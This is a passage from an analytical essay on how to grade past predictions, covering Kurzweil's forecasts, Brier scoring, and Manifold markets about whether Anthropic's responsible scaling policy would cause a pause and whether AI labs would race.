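Stuart Armstrong, who had helped develop the 2013 model of an AI race, asked volunteers to rate 172 predictions about 2009 from Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Nine volunteers he had recruited himself chose one of the two "true" ratings 42% of the time. A second group, recruited through a website called Youtopia, did so 30% of the time. Kurzweil had credited himself with either 102 correct out of 108 (94%) or 127 out of 147 (86%).

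Commenters on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested several reasons for the gap. Kurzweil would read his own vague sentences more charitably than strangers would. He and the volunteers might also disagree about the facts, because he might overestimate how far a technology had spread and they might not know about the latest products.

Assessors might also count predictions differently. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, but thought the second was trivial. A forecaster who pairs each uncertain claim with a trivial one can get half of them right without foreseeing anything.

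Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020, using 34 volunteers to rate 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 12% of the ratings were "true", 12% were "weakly true" and 52% were "false". Only five predictions got the same rating from every volunteer who rated them, and that rating was "false" each time.

The programmer Dan Luu objected to these percentages. Luu, in *futurist predictions* (2022), argued that a prediction is false as written unless it earns a plain "true". Luu also thought that pooling all the ratings made little sense, because volunteers had skipped some questions and so some predictions counted more than others. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply on LessWrong, tried four ways of deciding which of the 105 predictions the volunteers had judged true:

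- Three had an average rating that rounded to "true".
- Six had "true" as the middle rating.
- Eight had an average better than "weakly true".
- Fourteen had "true" as the most common rating.

The highest count is more than four times the lowest, although both come from the same ratings. A prediction about cochlear implants, which help deaf people hear, was among the 14 even though its average rating fell between "weakly true" and "cannot decide". The LessWrong author blamed phrases such as "very effective" and "widely used". The author personally thought eight of the 14 were true and five or six of those were not trivial.

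Luu also graded another list of Kurzweil's predictions, from Wikipedia, and found 7% correct. A widely repeated claim of 86% accuracy was based on the same list. Two other well-known futurists, John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler, had mostly made predictions too vague to score. Luu noticed that many futurists built their reputations by making vague predictions and claiming credit for anything similar that happened, or by making many predictions and counting only the successes. Someone who made 500 predictions, for example, could seem impressive by citing only the 20 that were correct.

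Admirers can also do this on a futurist's behalf. Some people credit Buckminster Fuller, the architect who popularised the geodesic dome, with predicting Bitcoin. In an interview, Fuller had described a future accounting system in which wealth was really energy, and producing bitcoins uses energy. Luu checked the interview and found that Bitcoin is not close to the system Fuller described.

Strict grading can also be unfair. The software engineer Steve Yegge made nine gradable predictions in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years. Luu scored them 4.5 out of nine as written, but between seven and eight with credit for getting the general direction right. The LessWrong reply includes a similar argument about dates. If someone in 1960 predicted something surprising for 2010 and it happened in 2011, they were wrong, but much less wrong than someone who predicted something for 1965 that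 still hasn't happened.

The small firm Arb Research graded predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for Karnofsky. In about eight weeks it collected 475 files, covering roughly a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and searched them for predictions. Asimov and Clarke each got about half right, and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky called the overall record fine, but admitted there was no clear standard for how many correct predictions would be good. He thought Asimov's successes were more impressive than Clarke's because they were less obvious.

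Readers disputed some of the grades. Heinlein had predicted that a continent-wide radar network with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb had marked this correct. After a reader objected, Arb's data collector agreed to change the grade to ambiguous, but the reader still thought the prediction was simply wrong. They also disagreed about Heinlein's remark that interplanetary travel "is yours when you pay for it". The data collector took this to mean cheap trips for consumers, while the reader took it to mean that governments could have interplanetary travel if they were willing to fund it, which is much closer to what happened. The data collector said most of the old predictions were extremely far from the kind of question a modern forecaster would accept.

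A high success rate isn't proof of foresight either. Luu reports that the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his public bets. Caplan words his bets precisely, but he mostly takes the safe side against people with extreme opinions. This is a good way to expose bad predictions, but it will never give early warning of a major change. Many other sensible people would have made the same bets, so his wins are little evidence that he has more foresight than they do. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* proposed a fairer test, in which non-experts would say in advance which of a futurist's predictions they agreed with. The futurist would get credit only for doing better than they did.

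### A checklist for old texts

These disputes suggest six things to look for in an old text. The table's last column builds up an invented prediction, dated September 2023, that a grader could have scored.

| Part | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "The labs" can mean any lab that happens to fit. | "OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic |
| Act | "Race" and "strain" cover many kinds of conduct. | will withdraw a published safety commitment and give competitors as a reason |
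| Deadline | Most things happen eventually. | before the end of 2026. |
| Probability | "Likely" can mean 55% or 95%. | I put this at 70%, |
| Condition | An author can invent an excuse afterwards. | provided no law has made the commitment compulsory. |
| What would count against it | A prediction that nothing could contradict earns no credit. | I'm wrong if all three keep their commitments, or withdraw them only for other stated reasons." |

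Anthropic's version 3.0 would have made this prediction correct. The wording depends on the reasons a company gives, which may be incomplete, but two graders would probably reach the same verdict.

Armstrong and Sotala treat conditional predictions about AI as a separate type. Their example is that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. If nobody builds such an AI, the prediction is neither right nor wrong. Similarly, a person who wrote "without regulation, the labs will race" made no prediction about a world with strict regulation. But someone who wrote "the labs will race" can't add that condition after a law has stopped them.

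A prediction can still have value when some parts, such as the date, are missing. Luu was very impressed by internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s that had no clear timeframe. The memos correctly predicted that the web browser would become a platform for other software, more important than any operating system, and explained how this could hurt Microsoft. Few rival views implied that those details were likely. A 2023 prediction with no timeframe could earn credit in the same way if it explained, for example, that a lab would keep its safety policy but turn the binding parts into recommendations for the whole industry.

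### Yudkowsky's rule for keeping count

When Yudkowsky asked readers to update after version 3.0, he also told them to "tally only how things *end up*" when judging his cynicism. He asked them not to declare him wrong as soon as they heard a promise that nobody had yet had to keep, or saw some arguable sign of hope.

This is good advice about promises. A company gets goodwill as soon as it publishes a safety commitment, but may not have to give anything up to keep it for years. Anyone who marked Yudkowsky wrong in September 2023 because Anthropic had promised to pause would have been relying on an announcement before seeing whether the company kept to it.

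But without a deadline, the rule also can't yet count against the pessimist while the promise stands, because it could still be broken later. Suppose that a flimsy promise has a 50% chance of being broken each year and a sturdy one has a 10% chance. Within three years, the chances are 87.5% for the flimsy promise and about 27% for the sturdy one, so a break in that time is about 3.2 times as likely if the promise was flimsy. Within 20 years, the chances are nearly 100% and about 88%, so a break is only about 1.1 times as likely. Someone who predicted only that the promise would be broken "eventually" therefore deserves very little credit when it is.

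The rule also discards evidence. With the same figures, each year in which the promise holds favours the "sturdy" view by a factor of 1.8 (0.9 / 0.5). A year in which keeping the promise requires no sacrifice should count for much less, but a year in which it requires a large one should count fully.

Yudkowsky suggested a better time to judge the prediction in another comment on the news. He wrote that, as far as he could recall, AI companies that promise to later do something expensive and safe always renege as soon as they have to pay for it. He named one exception, Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for his company DeepMind so that he could sell it to Google with an ethics board. Checking each promise when it becomes expensive could show the pessimist to be wrong as well as right, without anyone having to guess the year. It would also require a full list of such promises, since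 Yudkowsky was relying on memory.

Mowshowitz wrote that if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost, he will have been wrong and will say so publicly. This prediction could be proved wrong at any time but never conclusively right. The opposite is true of "the promise will fall." With a deadline, each prediction could be proved either right or wrong.

The best reply on Yudkowsky's behalf is that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster will almost certainly lose, though nobody can predict how many moves it will take or which piece will be captured first. The prediction isn't wrong just because the beginner captures a pawn early on.

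The reply works for chess because almost every path leads to the same end, the rules define when the game is over, and a game lasts only hours. It works fairly well for the claim that a company will eventually loosen a burdensome voluntary promise if its rivals never make one, because the pressure is constant and the company only has to give in once. It works less well for the claim that the labs will end up racing without restraint, because regulation, an agreement or one lab's large lead could each remove the pressure. People who disagree about those possibilities also disagree about the end point, so the pessimist can't assume it is easy to predict.

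Even where the reply works, it limits what the pessimist can claim to have known. Predicting that Anthropic would drop its promise shows no knowledge of when or how, just as predicting that the beginner will lose shows no knowledge of the opening moves. The reply must also apply to events that favour the pessimist. If the two and a half years in which the promise was in place were only part of the path, its removal in February 2026 might be too, since Anthropic could restore it or a government could make it law. Yudkowsky treated the removal as an end point, but his rule would have let him keep waiting if Anthropic had kept the promise.

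## Numerical forecasts and prediction markets

A forecast of "70%" is clearer than one of "likely", but later readers can still disagree about which event it referred to. Several of the best-known probabilities published about AI before 2023 were for events other than racing. A prediction market that opened soon after the first RSP was more relevant, but it was about whether Anthropic would pause, and there were several reasons to expect that it wouldn't.

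### Probabilities from before 2023

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, published a report that put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He multiplied the probabilities of several steps, including an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to build "APS systems" once these became feasible. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. It also makes and carries out plans, and has a fairly accurate picture of what it could achieve by gaining power over people.

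The 80% is not a forecast of racing, because a company could have strong incentives to build such a system even with no rivals, and ten rivals with the same incentives could still agree to test their systems carefully.

In a later forum comment, Yudkowsky recalled Carlsmith's estimate as "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI". Another commenter replied that this was false as stated, because the estimate was about strong incentives to build APS systems, not whether anyone would try, and APS systems are a much more specific category than agentic AI. Yudkowsky's version makes Carlsmith look worse, since companies were already trying to build AI agents when Yudkowsky wrote the comment. Hindsight bias may have distorted Yudkowsky's memory of the forecast, or he may have paraphrased it loosely. Either way, Carlsmith's report is a better source for his prediction than a critic's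 summary.

The same commenter thought 90% was about right for Carlsmith's step. Someone else offered to bet against that figure. They had searched the report briefly for a definition of "strong incentives" and found little, so they suggested counting spending of more than $1 billion a year. The commenter answered that they had meant something much larger, and that a different kind of AI might turn out to be more competitive by the time APS systems were feasible. The commenter later moved to about 95%. Carlsmith had given an exact probability, but these two informed readers could not agree on what would count as a strong incentive.

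Surveys from this period asked about things other than whether labs would race. In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide their probability among five scenarios, including war and deliberate misuse, and an "other" category. Many of the 75 respondents had strong opinions, but these largely cancelled out, so all the scenarios came out about equally likely. Competition between labs was not one of the options and could have contributed to any of them, so respondents who expected a race had no specific way to record it.

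In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked specialists and experienced forecasters for the probability of catastrophes, including human extinction caused by AI. Two people could give the same probability of extinction even if one expected the labs to race and the other expected them to cooperate but fail to prevent it. Metaculus's well-known early questions on general AI were about when it would arrive.

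None of these figures can confirm that a person expected racing.

### Kokotajlo's scenarios

In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Kokotajlo instead described the next five years of AI in a single story. He admitted that parts of it seemed implausible even to him and said he had kept them because he couldn't think of anything better. He fully expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly. He challenged anyone who later held that divergence against him to show a scenario they had written in 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

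This is a good challenge to people who claim they would have done better, but a weaker defence against criticism, because a reader can point out a mistake without having written a scenario.

In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then listed three exceptions. The US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as in Kokotajlo's scenario. An AI first beat humans at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, three years earlier than in the scenario. The scenario also included a rise in AI propaganda that had not happened. None of these exceptions bears on whether Kokotajlo expected labs to weaken their precautions because of rivals. Alexander was also not a neutral judge, because he had worked with Kokotajlo on AI 2027, a later scenario.

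In 2026 Kokotajlo graded his own essay in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. An author knows best what he meant, but he may grade his own predictions generously, as Kurzweil did, so it helps to have someone else grade them too.

A scenario is also hard to score because it has no probabilities. If a story has ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the whole story has only an 11% chance, so its author can think each step likely and still expect the story as a whole to be wrong. AI 2027 is harder still to score because it has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the leading developer slows down. Quoting only the first as a forecast of racing leaves out the other outcome its writers thought worth describing. They also published it in 2025, so it can't show what they expected in 2023.

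### How the Manifold question began

In October 2023, a few weeks after the first RSP appeared, Habryka and Hubinger argued about it under a post by Karnofsky, who didn't yet work at Anthropic. Habryka thought the policy specified basically no real conditions under which Anthropic would stop scaling. Hubinger called that clearly false, since the security requirements could trigger a pause on their own. Anthropic had promised that before it scaled further with ASL-3 models, it would have protections in place that made theft unlikely by criminals and similar groups, and expensive for states.

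Habryka replied that the requirements were a checklist that Anthropic could complete whenever it wanted. Completing it would cost money, but he would only call it a pause if Anthropic wanted to continue and was unable to, and he saw no realistic way for that to happen. Hubinger thought the order of events mattered because Anthropic had committed to wait if a model reached ASL-3 before the protections were ready.

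Hubinger then wrote that there was "a reasonable chance" the commitments would lead to a pause, and suggested a market on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions. A YES share pays Ṁ1, one unit of the play currency, if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no. At a price of 21%, a YES share costs about Ṁ0.21 and a NO share about Ṁ0.79, so people treat the price as the traders' combined estimate of the probability.

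Habryka set up the Manifold question *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them to pause*. It could resolve YES only if those commitments had caused Anthropic to delay scaling or the development of more powerful systems for at least a month. Habryka and Hubinger would decide the answer together. If they disagreed, Habryka would ask Buck Shlegeris, Nate Soares, Karnofsky, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu in turn until one of them gave an answer.

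The question had no fixed resolution date. At Hubinger's suggestion, Habryka edited it so that it would normally stay open until Anthropic reached ASL-4, because it would not be clear until then whether Anthropic had paused at ASL-3. The two of them could close it sooner if neither still expected the answer to change, for example because Anthropic had shut down or "RSPs aren't really a thing anymore".

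This is a fairly good design for a dispute between two people. A critic and an employee of Anthropic had to agree on the answer, and they named substitutes before either knew who would need one. But an employee might know about an internal pause that he could not discuss. Hubinger said he didn't know whether Anthropic would announce such a pause. And Karnofsky, the third substitute, later led the rewriting of the policy.

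### The price and its Brier score

During the debate over the first RSP, a commenter reported a price of 35% and said it had moved them somewhat towards thinking the security commitment was more concrete than they had believed. The price was 21% by February 2025 and 11% on Manifold in October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz put it at about 0% in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on 1 April 2026, five weeks after version 3.0 took effect.

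Mowshowitz gave a price and did not mention a resolution, which suggests that the question was still open, although the grounds for a NO were strong by then. Someone had asked on the question's page how it would resolve if Anthropic dropped its commitments. Habryka answered that he would choose YES if new commitments were roughly as strong or stronger in every respect, and NO if they had changed in various other ways, since the old ones would then not have mattered much. This exchange was on the page by February 2025, a year before version 3.0, so at least one person had considered that Anthropic might drop the commitments, though it doesn't show how likely they thought that was.

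The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. For one question with two possible answers it is

*B* = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to YES, and *o* is 1 if the answer is YES and 0 if it is NO. For several questions, the grader takes the average. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Somebody who says 50% every time always scores 0.25. Unlike the log score, the Brier score has a limit, so one confident mistake can't ruin a forecaster's record forever.

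| Date | Price of YES | Brier score if the answer is NO | Brier score if the answer is YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after the first RSP | 35% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| February 2025 | 21% | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| October 2025 | 11% | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| April 2026 | About 0% | About 0 | About 1 |

If the answer is NO, the scores improve from row to row, partly because the question got easier. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, which left much less room for a delay by October, and it had rewritten the policy by April 2026. A better test of foresight is to compare a person's forecast with the market price on the same day. A confident NO in April 2026 would score far better than the 2023 price but barely better than the price that day.

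Even in 2023, a confident NO would have earned only modest credit. Suppose a sceptic gave a pause a 5% chance when the market price was 35%. No pause happened, so the sceptic had given 95% to the actual outcome and the traders 65%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. A reader who had trusted the two equally should now be 59% confident that the sceptic had the better view. Mowshowitz wrote that everyone who said commitments wouldn't hold should get "Bayes points", but he didn't say how many. On this question they should get only a few, because the traders already thought a pause was unlikely.

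In the thread about Carlsmith's report, one commenter argued that people should give credit for correct predictions but ignore later claims that the answer had been obvious, because hindsight bias makes such claims easy to believe. Another replied that someone who calls an outcome obvious in advance takes a bigger risk, and should gain more if right and lose more if wrong. Both are right, the first about claims made after the event and the second about claims made before it. If "obvious" means 99% and "probable" means 70%, a forecaster who says "obvious" has a Brier score of 0.0001 when right and 0.98 when wrong, compared with 0.09 and 0.49 for one who says "probable". Someone who first says "obvious" after the event takes credit for the better score without having risked the worse one.

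### Opposite reasons to bet on NO

A person could have bought NO in 2023 for any of these reasons:

- Anthropic would have the required security ready in time, so it would never need to stop.
- Anthropic would loosen the security standard and then meet it.
- Anthropic would drop the commitment when it became inconvenient.
- Anthropic would stop, but for less than a month or for some other reason.

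All four bets would win, but the first reason reflects trust in Anthropic and the third distrust. Only the second and third reasons could involve racing, and then only if Anthropic changed its commitments because of rivals.

A NO reveals little about who was right, as some invented figures show. On the "empty" view, Anthropic will never let the commitment stop it, and the chance of a pause is 1%. On the "diligent" view, Anthropic intends to keep the commitment and will probably be ready in time, so the chance is 10%. On the "unprepared" view, it will keep the commitment but won't be ready, and the chance is 70%. A reader who starts with a third on each should, after a NO, have about 45% on "empty", 41% on "diligent" and 14% on "unprepared". A NO is therefore strong evidence against the view that the commitment would hurt Anthropic, but it barely distinguishes the cynical "empty" view from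 the admiring "diligent" one.

Someone who expected Anthropic to behave badly could also have bought YES on the question as Habryka wrote it. One such commenter thought it fairly likely that Anthropic would find dangerous capabilities, stop for a month or two, make a token effort at improving safety, and then carry on, and put the chance of a pause long enough to really solve the problems at about 5%.

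The story that Anthropic was diligent has considerable support from its record on the ASL-3 commitments, which the question covered. Karnofsky credits the RSP with a concerted company-wide effort to reach ASL-3 security. Mowshowitz, who is much more critical, also lists the ASL-3 safeguards among the policy's successes. Williams and Freund report that, under version 3.0, Anthropic still commits to at least ASL-3 protections at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. But the second reason on the list also has some support. Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month that it activated the protections, and Mowshowitz complains that it changed requirements somewhat when they were inconvenient.

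The cynical explanation fits better at the higher safety levels, where Anthropic withdrew its commitment to a higher standard of security against states before it had to meet that standard. The question mostly doesn't cover those levels.

Habryka has expressed two different views that both lead to a bet on NO, so the bet alone does not reveal the reasoning behind it. In 2023 he argued that Anthropic could simply complete the ASL-3 checklist, which is close to expecting Anthropic to be diligent. In 2026 he recalled having told people many times that nobody could achieve security against state-backed hackers, and that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 requirements before it had to meet them. He named Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, as someone who could confirm this. The two views are compatible because they concern different safety levels.

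Habryka added that his complaint at the time was that the promise was impossible to keep on almost any view of the world, not that Anthropic would sacrifice security to stay competitive. If he remembers correctly, he deserves credit for predicting that Anthropic would change its commitments, but that is different from predicting that AI labs would race.

### How resolution criteria decide the answer

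Much can depend on a question's resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how it is settled. In May 2026, for example, Manifold's market *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* had a price of 25% and only three traders. Its deadline is the end of that year. To count, a company must announce a concrete pause or limit and explicitly give safety as the main reason. It must also have a market capitalisation above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion.

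The title suggests something dramatic, but the criteria accept a delayed product release. The table applies them to some invented events.

| Event | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A large listed company delays a chatbot by two weeks, citing safety | YES | Delaying a release counts, and there is no minimum length |
| A private lab that investors value at $500 billion stops all training, citing safety | Unclear | It has no shares on a stock exchange, so it may have no "market capitalisation", and it may not have $50 billion in revenue |
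| A large company stops training after a break-in and cites security | Unclear | A trader could argue that security is part of safety, or that it isn't |
| A large company stops training because a new law requires it | NO | The question's author says that complying with regulation is not a safety-motivated pause |
| A large company announces that it will "prioritise safety" | NO | Statements without a concrete action don't count |

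The most trivial event in the table resolves YES most clearly, while the most dramatic one could resolve either way. This became a practical problem in the summer of 2026, when some labs halted part of their training. Somebody who had bought NO because they expected the big labs to race could lose the bet because of a two-week delay, but that loss would not show that they had misjudged the labs.

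Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* is easier to interpret because it is narrower. It was copied from a Metaculus question and used that question's resolution. To resolve yes, one of the three labs had to announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size, for any length of time, for safety reasons. In May 2025 the price was 12%, with 57 traders. The pauses of summer 2026 came after the deadline.

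That page also linked to related questions, on which traders gave a 16% chance that OpenAI would voluntarily pause its capabilities research before 2027, but a 62% chance that by 2027 it would announce that it was cooperating with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta or Google to reduce race dynamics. These prices are consistent, because a lab gives up much less by announcing cooperation than by pausing. But they fit badly with the idea that everyone expected unrestrained racing. The prices may have been out of date, since several other linked questions had deadlines that had already passed.

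Even detailed criteria can leave the answer to one person's judgement. Mowshowitz created the Manifold market *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* and settled it as YES in May 2025, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had said the protections were a precaution, because it had not determined that the model needed them but could no longer rule this out. One trader objected that the question was about the model's capabilities, not the safeguards Anthropic chose to apply. Another answered that a model is ASL-3 if it needs the precautions.

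Both readings are reasonable, but the same forecast scores very differently under each. Someone who gave YES a 10% chance has a Brier score of 0.81 under Mowshowitz's reading. If Mowshowitz had decided that the capability was unproven, and it had still been unproven at the end of the year, the score would have been 0.01.

### Play money, few traders and interested authors

Manifold users bet with play money, so they lose little on a bad bet. Some still take betting seriously because others can see their record. But someone with a strong opinion and no interest in the site has little reason to correct a price they think is wrong.

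Traders have less reason to correct a price when the question may take years to resolve. In February 2025 a trader who was certain that Anthropic would not pause could have bought NO for about Ṁ0.79 and received Ṁ1 at resolution, a gain of about 27%. At the October price the gain would have been about 12%. But the trader would have had to wait, possibly for years, until Anthropic reached ASL-4 or the two judges agreed to stop. Many people would rather use their play money on a question that ends next month. A price of 11% may therefore mean either that traders saw a one-in-nine chance or that nobody thought it worth tying up money to push the price lower.

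With few traders, one person can also move the price a lot. Habryka's question had 29 traders in both February and October 2025, but the amount of play money shown on the page rose by exactly Ṁ1,000, from Ṁ2,407 to Ṁ3,407. If that figure is the total of all trades, a single bet by one existing trader could explain the whole fall from 21% to 11%. The lower price would then reflect one person's opinion more than a general change of mind. The market on major tech companies has only three traders, so its price reflects very few opinions.

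Forecasting questions about labs also tend to be written by people who already have a view of the labs. Habryka criticised the RSP, wrote the question and was one of its two judges, and Manifold marked his answer about dropped commitments with a note that he "predicts NO". In the ASL-3 market, the trader who told Mowshowitz that the answer was YES had bought Ṁ2,750 of YES. None of this shows dishonesty. Habryka had given an Anthropic employee an equal say, and people who care about a question usually write it. But an author can unknowingly choose wording that favours their side, so readers should check who wrote a question before they treat its result as a neutral test.

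### What a person's own trades show

A market price doesn't reveal what any particular person believed, least of all someone who didn't trade. The 35% price from 2023 can't show whether Yudkowsky or McInnis expected a pause. It does count against the stronger claim that everybody knew a pause would never happen, although it came from at most 29 users of one website, which is a poor sample.

A person's own trades are much better evidence about that person. In the comments on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the sceptic who had looked for Yudkowsky's early criticism said Mowshowitz's views were better documented because he "has NO bets" on Habryka's question, meaning that he had bet on NO. The website records when each trade happened, and the trader can't change the record afterwards.

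A trade still has to be interpreted using its price and date. Someone who bought NO when YES stood at 35% presumably thought the chance of a pause was below 35%, but their estimate could have been 30% or 1%. If they kept buying until the price reached 10%, they probably thought the chance was below 10%. A small bet that stops early is harder to interpret, because the trader may have agreed with the new price or lost interest. A NO bought in October 2023 shows an expectation about the first RSP, while one bought in March 2026 reflects news the trader had already read.

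The trader's losing bets on other questions count too, just as failed spoken predictions do. A question's author can edit it after trading has started, as Habryka did, so a careful reader would check which version was in force when the trader bet.

Even a large, early and well-documented bet on NO doesn't show why the trader made it. A short comment posted with the bet, such as "They'll rewrite the policy once a rival catches up", would have distinguished the trader from those who bought NO because they trusted Anthropic's security team.

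## Where recorded expectations were wrong

Someone can correctly expect AI labs to race and still be wrong about which labs will race, what will restrain them, or how far they will go. These mistakes are easy to forget afterwards because "we expected racing" is still true, just as merging two outcomes into one made Ana look better in the scoring example. Several people in the AI safety debate have admitted mistakes about lab founders or governments, and others have argued over what they had said about China. Some of the cynics may also have been wrong, given the labs' pauses in 2026.

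### Trust in founders

Bensinger recalls that when MIRI privately expressed doubts about OpenAI in its early days, people replied that it was crucial to support Sam Altman and Elon Musk because Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was untrustworthy. Something similar happened in 2021. Researchers who had fallen out with OpenAI's executives left to found Anthropic and said they wanted to put safety first. Prominent people in the AI safety community recommended that engineers apply there, and wealthy allies invested.

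Anyone who supported Anthropic because they distrusted OpenAI can truthfully say they expected OpenAI to race. But if they thought Anthropic would be the exception, they did not expect "the labs" to race. Their support alone doesn't show that they thought this, because a person might expect every lab to race and want the most careful one to win.

Some people expected Anthropic to hold back. Bloom recalls that in 2022 Anthropic employees told him the company had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, and offered this as a reason to worry less. Mowshowitz writes that he had the same impression. By April 2026 he considered Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and its model Claude Opus 4.6 to be very clearly at the frontier. He allowed that Anthropic may never have strictly promised not to push the frontier, and that the message may have changed as people passed it on. Mowshowitz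 bet against a pause on Habryka's Manifold question, but he had believed this other reassurance about Anthropic.

Habryka says that when he asked Anthropic employees about this earlier reassurance, they told him that the RSP was binding, unlike any vague promise about capabilities. When he said he doubted that Anthropic could ever withstand state-backed hackers, many of them replied that he must be bad at thinking about computer security and should defer to Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief.

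Habryka says this confidence influenced people's views on other questions. When people told him that the US had to beat China to powerful AI, he would reply that China could simply steal the model weights. They answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing theft, so preventing it had to be possible. These people expected a race, since they wanted to win one. They were wrong about whether the winner could keep its model from being stolen, and a claim to have "expected racing" would hide that mistake.

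Bensinger admitted that he may have misjudged people's character by underestimating how many at the two companies would rationalise broken promises. He gave no date or probability for his earlier view, so nobody can measure the error. But his admission is more credible than most recollections, because his institute had doubted OpenAI from the start and he could easily have claimed complete foresight.

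### Regulation and coordination

Several defenders of the first RSP saw it as a step towards law. In 2023 Karnofsky wrote that people who disagreed about the size of the risk could all support such policies. He expected this broader consensus to make well-designed, well-enforced regulation easier to get. Hubinger also thought that RSPs would work mainly by leading to regulation.

Some of this happened. Mowshowitz credits the RSP with helping to get the idea of a safety framework into two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but he also calls government action painfully slow.

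The people involved have described this failure in different ways. Bowman was the most direct, admitting that Anthropic had misjudged the political environment. Hubinger told readers to put less weight on his theory of how RSPs would help, because regulation had become extremely unlikely, but said he had always made clear that the theory depended on regulation. Karnofsky wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not his main reason for the revision, because they were not a very recent discovery.

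Hubinger's defence is partly fair. If he said in advance that RSPs needed regulation, the lack of regulation does not refute him on that point. But he also saw a "reasonable chance" of a pause in 2023, and that was a forecast about Anthropic itself. Karnofsky also has some support in writing, because he had suggested in an earlier paper that voluntary commitments could include an escape clause for when a less careful developer was close to building more capable models.

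Someone who believed in 2023 that labs would race unless governments intervened, and that governments probably would, expected a fairly restrained industry. If they now remember only the first belief, they will think they predicted 2026 much better than they did.

The correction may also have gone too far. Around the time of version 3.0, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple wrote that voluntary commitments had been a nice idea in 2024, when they might have led to a multilateral agreement, but that this was no longer plausible. Bowman endorsed the statement. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry slowdown and for rules that would block the training or deployment of dangerous models without matching safeguards (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's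 president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits of their own (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Proposals from two companies are far from a multilateral agreement, but they make "unlikely" a better description of its prospects than "no longer plausible".

### Whether China would compete

The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many people with its openly released V3 and R1 models. In 2025 a LessWrong post, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, collected confident statements that China would not compete with American labs and accused the community of not admitting its mistakes. Some of the people it criticised replied.

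Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI company Conjecture, said on a podcast that there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. About two years later, he defended the statement as true when he made it, arguing that only American companies had been stoking the race then and that others had joined since. He compared his critics to people in 2008 blaming someone for saying in 2006 that there was no recession.

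The comparison doesn't quite work, because "we are not in a recession" describes the present, while "there is no appreciable risk of a recession" is also about the future and would have been a serious mistake in 2006. Leahy did say that the world had got worse over those two years and that his later interviews reflected this. He had therefore changed his mind about who was racing, but he denied that the old statement was wrong.

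The journalist Garrison Lovely had a better defence, because the full text of what he wrote shows that the post had turned his criticism of a source into a failed prediction. He had examined a 793-page report by a US congressional commission after one of its commissioners said that China was racing towards AGI. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in sections recommending that the US race to build it, and concluded that the report contained no evidence for the commissioner's claim. He added that he was not ruling out that China was rushing to build AGI.

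Lovely had shared a comment by Gwern Branwen about China, and he conceded that part of it had not held up well. He also thought that DeepSeek had made the Chinese government more interested in AGI. But he didn't consider DeepSeek's success evidence that "China" was racing. He suggested that a government would be racing if it did something dramatic, such as concentrating large amounts of computing power in nationalised projects. The post's author dismissed this as semantics, arguing that China had obviously caught up. But a company can catch up without any push from its government, so the two were arguing about different predictions.

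Another statement in the collection has held up less well. A forum user called Eva_B wrote that China had "neither the resources nor any interest" in competing with the US to develop AGI. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's November 2026 essay, in which he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei has a reason to stress Chinese competition, because he argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Even if the true gap is twice as large, China had enough resources to compete. Its interest in AGI is harder to judge, since a company may want good models without sharing American ideas about what they will become.

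Two other commenters were unusually careful about hindsight. One remembered expecting some unknown Chinese lab to appear from nowhere and do something great, but called this "awfully vague". Another wrote that China's interest had been quite clear, and added, "I say in hindsight of course".

Someone who expected a race among three Western companies might reasonably have thought that a deal among the three would end it. A race that includes Chinese developers needs a different solution. Anyone who left those developers out should therefore check which of their policy ideas depended on that mistake, even if they were right that there would be a race.

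### What the cynics said would change their minds

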